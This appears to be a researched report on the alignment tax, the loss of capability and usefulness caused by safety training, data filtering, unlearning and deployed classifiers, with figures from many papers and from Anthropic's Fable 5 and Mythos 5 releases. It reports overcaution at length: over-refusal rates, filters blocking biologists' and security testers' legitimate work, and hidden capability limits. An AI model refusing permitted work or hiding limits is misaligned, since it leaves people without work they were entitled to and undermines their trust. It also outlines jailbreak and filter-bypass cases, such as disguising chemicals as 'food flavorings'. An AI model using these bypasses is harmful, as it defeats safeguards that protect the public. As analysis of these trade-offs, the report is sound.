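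In Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, two stages of ordinary safety training lowered the score for following precise instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%, while the same stages with the corrected steps left it at 64.0%. Resistance to harmful requests rose from 44.8% to 95.5% with ordinary training and to 97.1% with the corrected version. The correction worked less well on Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. Instruction-following fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary training and to 57.7% with the correction, which also left the model somewhat less resistant to harmful requests than ordinary training did.

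The method protects only the abilities it measures. Qwen's score on the academic exam MMLU fell from 73.5% to 72.1% with ordinary training and to 70.6% with the correction. When the researchers protected only the helpfulness direction, the model recovered little of its lost ability to answer factual questions. The extra calculations also lengthened a one-stage training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in 10,000 general examples took longer still, at over four hours.

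*SAVeR²* corrects a step only when it conflicts with reasoning. If the safety examples in the imaginary model had called for (1, 2), the total in the third calculation would have been +1, which means no conflict. *SAVeR²* would leave that step alone, while the earlier method would change it to (1.5, 1.5) and discard a part that helps reasoning. *SAVeR²* also trains on safety and reasoning problems together, and favors the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. For harmful requests, the model receives separate rewards for assessing the request's danger in its reasoning, producing nothing malicious, giving an answer consistent with that assessment, and offering constructive advice.

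The researchers tested three models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The average score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4% to 73.8% in the one with 14 billion. In the one with 7 billion, it fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while the average on the safety tests rose from 44% to 93%. This is a far better trade-off between safety and capability than *Safety Tax* found.

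However, the claim that it eliminates the tax is too strong. On one of the two coding tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss that is mostly not visible in the average. A 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. When the researchers left out the correction but kept the rest of the method, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on mathematics and 1.2 lower on the same coding test, so the correction accounts for only part of the improvement over cruder methods. These results mostly agree with *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which concluded from earlier work that such remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight drawback.

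### Over-refusal

A model can keep all of its mathematical ability and still refuse customers' harmless requests. Mathematics tests cannot detect this over-refusal, so researchers measure it with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

On three sets of harmless questions, the 7-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²* refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after it. The researchers then added harmless examples to the training and rewarded the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering them well. Over-refusal fell to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless questions as it had before safety training, including 39% of those in the hardest set. Three rival methods produced over-refusal rates between 35% and 65%. Training on the SafeChain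 examples produced a rate of only 2%, but raised the safety score only slightly, from 51.7% to 59.3%.

The safety scores reported with the model's reasoning results are identical to those of the version that refused 47.7% of harmless questions, so the model that kept nearly all of its reasoning ability was apparently the one with the worse over-refusal. A buyer who saw only the reasoning scores would see a drop of less than a point and miss the over-refusal.

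These questions are deliberately difficult, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary customer would see. Counting refusals also misses answers that comply but leave out usable steps or part of the subject. Yoon and colleagues found such answers when they compared models with copies stripped of their refusal mechanism.

They also found that this loss depends on the user's language. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 lost more usefulness in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, while Llama 3.3's losses were more even across languages. In most of the non-English cases, safety training reduced harmful answers by less than in English and reduced usefulness by more. Chinese speakers got about the same protection as English speakers, but most of the models lost more usefulness in Chinese.

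Removing a refusal mechanism may damage other parts of a model, so Yoon and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One copy then got another 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. In English, the judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9% of comparisons. In the four other languages the researchers could test, it preferred that copy in an average of 41.6% of comparisons.

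English speakers lost the most from safety training here, the reverse of the result for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that barely took effect outside English, as in the larger Qwen3 model. The copy without safety training was trained on a third more ordinary instructions, which may explain some of its advantage. But a developer with a fixed number of training examples would also have to choose between safety examples and ordinary ones, so it is reasonable to count that part of the advantage in the alignment tax.

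### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

Somebody who asks ChatGPT how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses this as an example of a dual-use question. A model trained to refuse has to judge the person's intent, often from little evidence. In the research paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) worded the same detailed question about firing circuits in two ways and put both versions to OpenAI's o3. It gave full instructions when the wording was dry and technical, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

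Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the person's intentions. One reward model scores how helpful the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how well it follows the safety policy. Training multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, full instructions for something dangerous might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This reward favors the most useful answer that is still safe. If no direct answer is safe, the model can still earn a reward by explaining why and suggesting something else. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" behavior that Bai and colleagues wanted but lacked the data to train. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing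 body of research moving in the same direction.

Multiplying the scores still allows an answer that breaks the policy slightly to win if it is helpful enough. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would earn 0.72 and beat the safe explanation. How often this happens depends on how low the safety model scores borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same amount of safety training and were meant to differ only in its method. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations on sensitive subjects. The version trained for safe answers was safer on dual-use questions and about as safe on the rest. Its failures were less severe, and its safe answers were substantially more helpful. OpenAI reports the same pattern for GPT-5 compared with o3, though those models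 differ in many other ways.

The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret than the gain in safety because the researchers averaged helpfulness only over answers they had judged safe. This leaves out cases where the refusal-trained model gave too much detail, such as its answer to the question about firing circuits. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, suggested the user consult the manufacturer's data and the fire regulations, and offered to draft a checklist. For a licensed fireworks technician, that is less useful than o3's full answer. Safe completions help honest users whom the older method would have refused, but can be less useful to those who would have received a full answer.

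### A smaller tax or a negative one

Safe completions improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training a model to refuse. A company that has already decided to restrict its model therefore has a good commercial reason to switch. But the comparison leaves out the helpful-only model. In the earlier invented example, a helpful-only model was worth 180 and a harmless one 172. A better method might raise the harmless model's value to 177, which is 5 more than under the old method but still 3 less than the helpful-only model, so an alignment tax would remain.

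The tax on usefulness would be negative only if customers preferred the restricted model's answers to unrestricted ones. They may sometimes prefer them, for instance when a person in distress gets good advice instead of the dangerous information they asked for. But honest customers who want the details that the policy withholds probably won't often prefer the restricted answer.

The corrected training steps have a similar limit. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes helpful interactions along with harmful ones, so at best it leaves the abilities it protects roughly as they were. *SAVeR²* keeps the helpful interactions, so its safety training could in principle improve reasoning. Two of its models did improve slightly, but the same training included mathematics and coding problems, which may account for some or all of the gain. A developer could train on those problems without the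 safety examples, so the right baseline is training on reasoning alone. The researchers use that baseline to measure the tax at each step when they derive the method, but their main results compare the finished model with the one they started from.

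## Experiments that remove knowledge or skills

Refusal training leaves the unwanted knowledge in the model. Removing that knowledge can weaken the model's general ability and legitimate skills close to the removed one, and it can take additional computation. Most experiments have focused on general ability, where the damage is smallest.

### Filtering documents before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's pretraining text keeps the model ignorant of it. They chose biology relevant to biological weapons and measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

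The filter works in two stages. First, a keyword search checks every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of research papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training text. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then checks the remaining 8% and discards those that resemble the dangerous papers.

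O'Brien and colleagues tried several combinations. Their strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword search flags, which is 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final part that contains more science. Their weak filter differs only in the final part, where it uses the classifier and discards 5.0%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the weapons-related questions.

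| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, with choices shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, without choices shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Lambada | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The strong filter lowered the average of the four general tests by half a point, while the weak filter raised it by almost two points. Nearly all of that gain came from Lambada, and the average of the other three tests rose by only 0.1. It is therefore safer to conclude that the weak filter did no measurable harm to general ability than that it had a negative tax.

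Filtering added 0.61% to 0.83% to the number of calculations in training. This share should shrink as models grow, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. Filtering took a larger share of chip time. It used about 2,900 chip-hours (80 high-end chips for about a day and a half), while training one model took about 15,600. A developer can reuse the filtered text for later models, but it needs expert labels to build the filter, and new labels for each subject it wants to remove. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

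In return, the developer gets a more durable safeguard. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred. This matters most to companies that publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, since they can't monitor users or take a model back. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. The developer therefore saves less on those safeguards, which lowers S in the earlier test of whether a measure pays for itself.

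### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword search on a labeled mixture of papers and web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. The search terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep biology, a neighboring subject. Their classifier considers the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In an article about growing vegetables indoors, such a filter can drop a mention of salmonella and keep everything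 else. A document-level classifier labeled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculated how much training computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as a model trained with each method. In the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000. Document filtering was equivalent to a factor of about 30.

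Both factors grew with model size, because a filtered model gains less medical knowledge from extra computation. Suppose, with invented exponents, that error on medical text falls in proportion to C^−0.10 in an ordinary model and C^−0.05 in a filtered one, where C is the training computation. The ordinary model then reaches the filtered model's error with C^0.5 units of computation, so the factor is C / C^0.5, or C^0.5. At 10,000 units the factor is 100, and at 1,000,000 units it is 1,000. This growth is good for safety, but it means small experiments underestimate how much people with legitimate uses for the removed subject would lose in a large model.

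On multiple-choice tests, the largest filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one in subjects other than biology, and token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine. Stricter filters reduced performance in every subject.

These scores don't measure some practical drawbacks. Filtering has to start early, because it was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of training had passed. A developer therefore has to choose what to remove before it can test what the model would be able to do.

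The filtered models also tended to give bad answers instead of replying that they didn't know. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model compared symptoms, while the document-filtered model described both as ranges of temperature. A company might well prefer a refusal. When trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

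### Losses in neighboring subjects

General scores can stay level while one group of customers loses a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues checked what their models had kept with two selections of MMLU questions, both of which leave out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the removed subject. The other general tests cover reading and everyday situations, so none of these tests measures how well the models still answer a virologist's questions.

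WMDP-Bio, the test of what a filtered model should lose, also covers some useful knowledge. One of its six categories is research on viral vectors, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. When a filtered model gets such a question wrong, the researchers count it as a success, but the model is also less useful to a gene therapist. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

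Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the effect on the neighboring subject separately. They also removed medical knowledge, from models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and added a method of their own, which filters out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. The table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss on correct answers, compared with a model trained on everything. A higher loss means the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability.

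| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Document filtering hurt biology knowledge about 15 times as much as it hurt general knowledge, and for the other methods the ratio was roughly 4 to 8. An average over many subjects would hide most of the damage to biology.

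With either kind of filtering, biology lost about a third as much as medicine, so token filtering did not have the advantage that Rathi and Radford found. The comparison is not direct, because Glarou and Jaggi set the strictness of token filtering with their own method in mind. Their method was much more selective, with biology losing only a seventh as much as medicine. Reversing it also took about 20 times as much retraining as reversing filtering alone. Some of the damage to neighboring subjects therefore comes from crude methods, and further research could reduce it.

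*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in virology itself. Protein models learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

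Predictions about mutations were scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without a filter, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins filtered out. For non-viral proteins, the filter made almost no difference, with gains of 0.232 and 0.231. A laboratory that designs antiviral drugs would therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a larger model, while one that studies plant enzymes would lose almost nothing.

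The loss in predicting protein sequences was also concentrated among human viruses outside the category that the researchers call pathogens of concern, especially retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models predicted this family's sequences best, so performance on it had the furthest to fall. Maiwald and colleagues did not train a model with only the pathogens of concern removed, which might have spared HIV researchers this loss.

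Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing. An honest laboratory could also pay this if the model were openly released, so the filter may burden virologists less than the scores suggest, but the low cost also means that the filter offers less protection.

Filtering may slightly improve a model on other subjects, because a developer with a fixed training budget spends it on the text or proteins that remain. The largest filtered protein model was 0.6 percentage points better at one structural task on non-viral proteins. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter slightly reduced the loss on general text, though not on general test questions. For customers who never need the removed subject, this could amount to a small negative tax. But the gain does not come from safety, since a developer could get a similar improvement by cutting any text those customers don't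 need.

### Deleting an ability after training

Unlearning is further training that deletes an ability from a finished model. It suits a developer who discovers the danger only after pretraining, and it needs far less computation than a new pretraining run. A common method pushes the model's internal activity toward a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject and penalizes any change in that activity on a second set of texts. But the second set can't cover everything worth keeping.

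Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing removal methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove the ability to program in Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, while keeping Python and Bash, a language for typed computer commands. They ran the programs the model wrote and allowed a drop of less than 10 percentage points in the share that worked in each of Python and Bash.

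Edits to all 36 layers of the model were hard to stop in time. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly over hundreds of steps, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps. In another experiment, Proud and Fram tried to stop each run as soon as it had removed enough Perl, but three of the five runs exceeded the limit for Bash first. They then added Bash to the protected examples, and all five new runs exceeded the limit. Edits to a single layer stayed within the limits in all five runs, but did not withstand even slight retraining.

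Facts about film directors were easier to remove than Perl. Every version of the method removed them within the limits in at least two of five runs, while the versions that edited several layers succeeded on Perl in at most two. But all 24 attempts to remove geography facts with this kind of edit did more damage than Proud and Fram allowed. They conclude that unlearning alone cannot yet support a safety case for an openly released model.

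In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) altered the model's internal activity instead of editing its parameters. Their system compares each question with the subjects to be forgotten and intervenes only if it finds a close match. They tested it on Llama models that had learned facts about invented authors. General usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.01 of its original level at all three model sizes, whether the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the material. When the model had to forget 5%, three of the methods that edit parameters reduced usefulness to zero at every size.

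Turani and colleagues' method withholds knowledge instead of removing it from the model's parameters. It works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. It is also designed not to affect unrelated questions, so a score for general usefulness is weak evidence of how it affects people who ask about something close to the forbidden subject.

### Incidental knowledge and paid skills

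How much removing knowledge hurts a developer's product depends on what its customers ask. If 98% of the questions to a general assistant concern neither biology nor medicine, and 1% concern each, Glarou and Jaggi's figures for document filtering give an average increase in loss of 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.44 + 0.01 × 1.27, or about 0.05. A company that serves hospitals and drug makers might get 50% general questions and 25% in each of the two subjects. Its average increase would be 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 1.27, or about 0.44, more than nine times as much. Filtering also puts nothing in place of the lost medical knowledge, whereas a chemical plant can replace a toxic solvent with a safer one.

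Removal may also work better on incidental knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not against broad tendencies such as toxic language. Their explanation doesn't cover programming skills, but these may also be hard to isolate because they overlap with one another. The damage to Bash in Proud and Fram's experiments is consistent with such overlap.

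In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to give each user a different level of access to one model by switching off parts of its internal calculations. They searched for settings that lowered scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then tested the chosen settings on questions they had held back. On these new questions, the reductions shrank by half or more, and in cybersecurity the restricted model did better than the unrestricted one. Scores in related college subjects, which had sometimes risen during the search, fell on the new questions.

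Cybersecurity may be harder to suppress because it draws on ordinary programming, but a test of one method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters is weak evidence for that. Vanagas and colleagues also caution that their settings are only a proxy for real capabilities, and that the method does not protect against people who can retrain the model.

Even a method that reliably removed hacking skills could be expensive, because many customers pay for programming. A defender who looks for flaws in a company's software needs many of the same skills as an attacker. Vanagas and colleagues tested college computer science as the neighboring subject for cybersecurity, but it is too broad to show how much a defender would lose.

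### Modules that a developer can switch off

A developer may want to sell a model with virology knowledge to vaccine researchers and keep that knowledge from everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted customers a filtered model and a database of the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest training the removed material back into a second version of the model, which they expect to be reasonably efficient. Training a separate filtered model for every kind of customer would be far more expensive. Four subjects that can each be included or left out give 16 combinations, each needing its own training run.

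*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get all of these combinations from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic add a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from only some of it. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in its own module, which the developer can later switch off.

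One experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The model kept or lost knowledge of each subject about as well as models trained separately on filtered data, and training it took a fifth of the compute needed to train five such models. The modular approach also closely matched data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

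The modules somewhat reduce general ability. In a smaller test on children's stories, the modular model was as good at ordinary stories as a standard model that had completed 94% of its training, so a developer would need roughly 6% more computation to make up the difference. Separately filtered models reached 96%. In a related test, the figure was about 88% whether the model had 4 modules or 20, so adding modules did not noticeably reduce general ability further.

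These results support only half of AE Studio's claim that alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge". The modules cordoned off the knowledge with only a slight loss of general ability, but they did not improve it. They can also reduce U, the value of the uses that customers lose, because a developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine company and keep its business. Roland and colleagues' method makes it cheaper to restrict a skill that some customers pay for, but the developer then has to check who those customers are and protect the full model from theft.

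## Costs and returns in deployed systems

Stable Diffusion and Midjourney attracted more users than OpenAI's more restricted DALL·E 2. But as Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which would have attracted users whatever its restrictions.

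Leike argues that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. A company whose product costs 10% more than its competitors' could lose many customers in the long run. But this assumes that the products are about equally good. A company with a much better model can give up some performance and still sell the best product.

### What a filter costs to run

The drawbacks of filters are easier to measure than those of most safety measures, because a developer can switch a filter on and count the extra computation and refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The researchers wrote rules about what users may and may not get, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained other models to tell them apart. One filter checks each request, and another scores the answer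 as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

The prototype was hard to break but useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then described harmless content in much more detail, reset the cut-off scores and built the filters from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

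These figures describe a filter for chemical weapons alone. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also increased more for harmless questions about chemistry, so the alignment tax was higher for chemists than for the average user.

The 23.7% increase in computation is more than twice Leike's 10%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede that the overhead and the refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic by then, is an author of both papers.

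The later paper describes three changes. The researchers first replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. Attackers had told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which is easy to miss in the answer alone. The new filter caught more attacks but needed 50% more computation. The researchers then had a small filter check everything and pass only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity Claude already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

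| Version | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Engineers had therefore cut the computing tax from about 24% to about 1% within about a year, compared with Leike's 10%.

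The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final change raised refusals slightly. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks in a month of traffic, so the share of harmless requests refused must be lower. The evidence on security is limited too, because the last row of the table is based on a single serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

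According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a cheap filter looks for sensitive topics and a more expensive one examines what the first finds. For subjects this narrow, the tax is now small enough for almost any company to bear. It is still positive, and it grows when a developer has to restrict subjects that many customers care about.

### One model with two levels of restriction

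According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released one model under two names in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity and for most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. When one of Fable 5's filters was triggered, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported in its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that Fable 5 therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

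Anthropic said that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they were stricter than ideal. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so false alarms are rarer still. Sending a request to an older model also does less damage than refusing it. Suppose an answer from Opus is worth 80% of one from Fable. If 5% of sessions run entirely on Opus, the average loss is only 1%, but a biologist whose every session triggers the filters loses 20%.

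Mythos and Fable are the same model with different restrictions, so comparing them measures the tax on a commercial product. Anthropic released version 5.1 of both in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives Mythos 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, a loss of about 8% of the score. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise cybersecurity filters intervened. The test has 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster, so the cybersecurity restriction lowered performance on work that had little to do with cybersecurity. The size of the loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

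A loss of 8% is close to the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive. But Fable 5.1 still scored far above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 37.3% in Anthropic's comparison, so a customer choosing between the two would have taken the restricted model. If a rival had been only three points behind Mythos, the same restriction would have put Fable in second place.

The restriction also made the product slightly harder to control. According to paddo, the filters sent 64% of requests in one series of simulated attacks to an older model. The successful attacks all came from that model's answers rather than the 2,826 that Fable gave itself. The comparison is partly unfair to the older model, since it receives the most suspicious requests. But paddo quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Fable with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the older models answer some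 requests that Mythos would have refused.

### Whose work the filters blocked

Many of the false alarms were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

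Other blocked requests came from professionals doing their jobs. Anthropic listed several security activities that it expected to block until it could check who was asking, including penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, and security assessments of industrial control systems. Defenders also regularly test systems using some techniques that Anthropic prohibits outright, such as evading security software.

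Biologists were affected more severely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the blocking became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In June, Anthropic said many users had called the safeguards overly broad, but offered this as evidence of their strength.

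Another restriction caused trouble because it was hidden. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the people affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". In a reply quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible limit, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. The company made the limits visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden version would look better if only false alarms were counted, but that count omits the trust the company lost.

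Anthropic loosened most of its restrictions within months. In August a new biology filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to an older model. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not, so Fable was still unusable for professional drug development. In September Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity filters interrupted a typical session of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

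Better engineering accounts for some of this. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology filter with advice from experts and retrained it, and it says the November filters are as strong as the earlier ones. In September, however, it also began allowing Fable to search software for flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. When a company permits more, it lowers the tax by reducing the safety measure rather than by providing the same safety more efficiently.

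Customers who need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company has expanded its programs for vetting biomedical and cybersecurity organizations. Vetting recovers some of the lost business, but it takes time and staff, and it doesn't reach everyone. In September, for example, only American organizations could get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also sells the results of the unrestricted model without selling access to the model itself. Its code-scanning product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos and gives customers a list of flaws and suggested repairs.

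### What a failure can cost the developer

The best-documented example of the return on a safeguard is a loss that one might have prevented, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on both models. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters with prompts that got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone on June 12 and did not restore general access to Fable until July 1.

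Nobody seems to have suffered an attack, and Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws. The failure still cost the company 19 days of sales from its best publicly available model. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often, which made the model somewhat less useful.

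To compare such a loss with the price of a filter, suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from a model and spends $500 million a year on the computers that run it. A 19-day suspension costs about $52 million in sales, and the company still has to pay for the computers. A filter that adds 1% to the computing bill costs $5 million a year. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a suspension by about 10 percentage points, even if it prevents no other loss. A filter like the 2025 version, which added 23.7%, would cost about $119 million a year, more than the company would save if the filter prevented one such suspension every year.

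The calculation leaves out the revenue lost when customers never come back, which would favor the filter, and the cost of the staff who build it, which would count against it. Staff can be a large part of the expense. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving in staff from other teams, who could otherwise have been improving the product.

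The suspension is also ambiguous evidence that safeguards pay for themselves. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, and the government restricted it anyway, while weaker models that could find the same flaws apparently stayed on sale. A developer might conclude that it needs stronger filters, or that the problem was releasing such a capable model. The account also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in describing the bypass as minor. Still, the episode shows that a government can impose losses on a developer for a failure before anyone is harmed, which adds to the losses a safeguard can prevent.

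### Selling sooner

Restrictions can also earn a company money by letting it release a model sooner. Since April, Anthropic had been offering an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group at more than twice the price of Fable 5. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise biology filter would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. The crude filter was ready in June, so the company could sell the model to programmers, analysts and other customers who didn't need it for virology.

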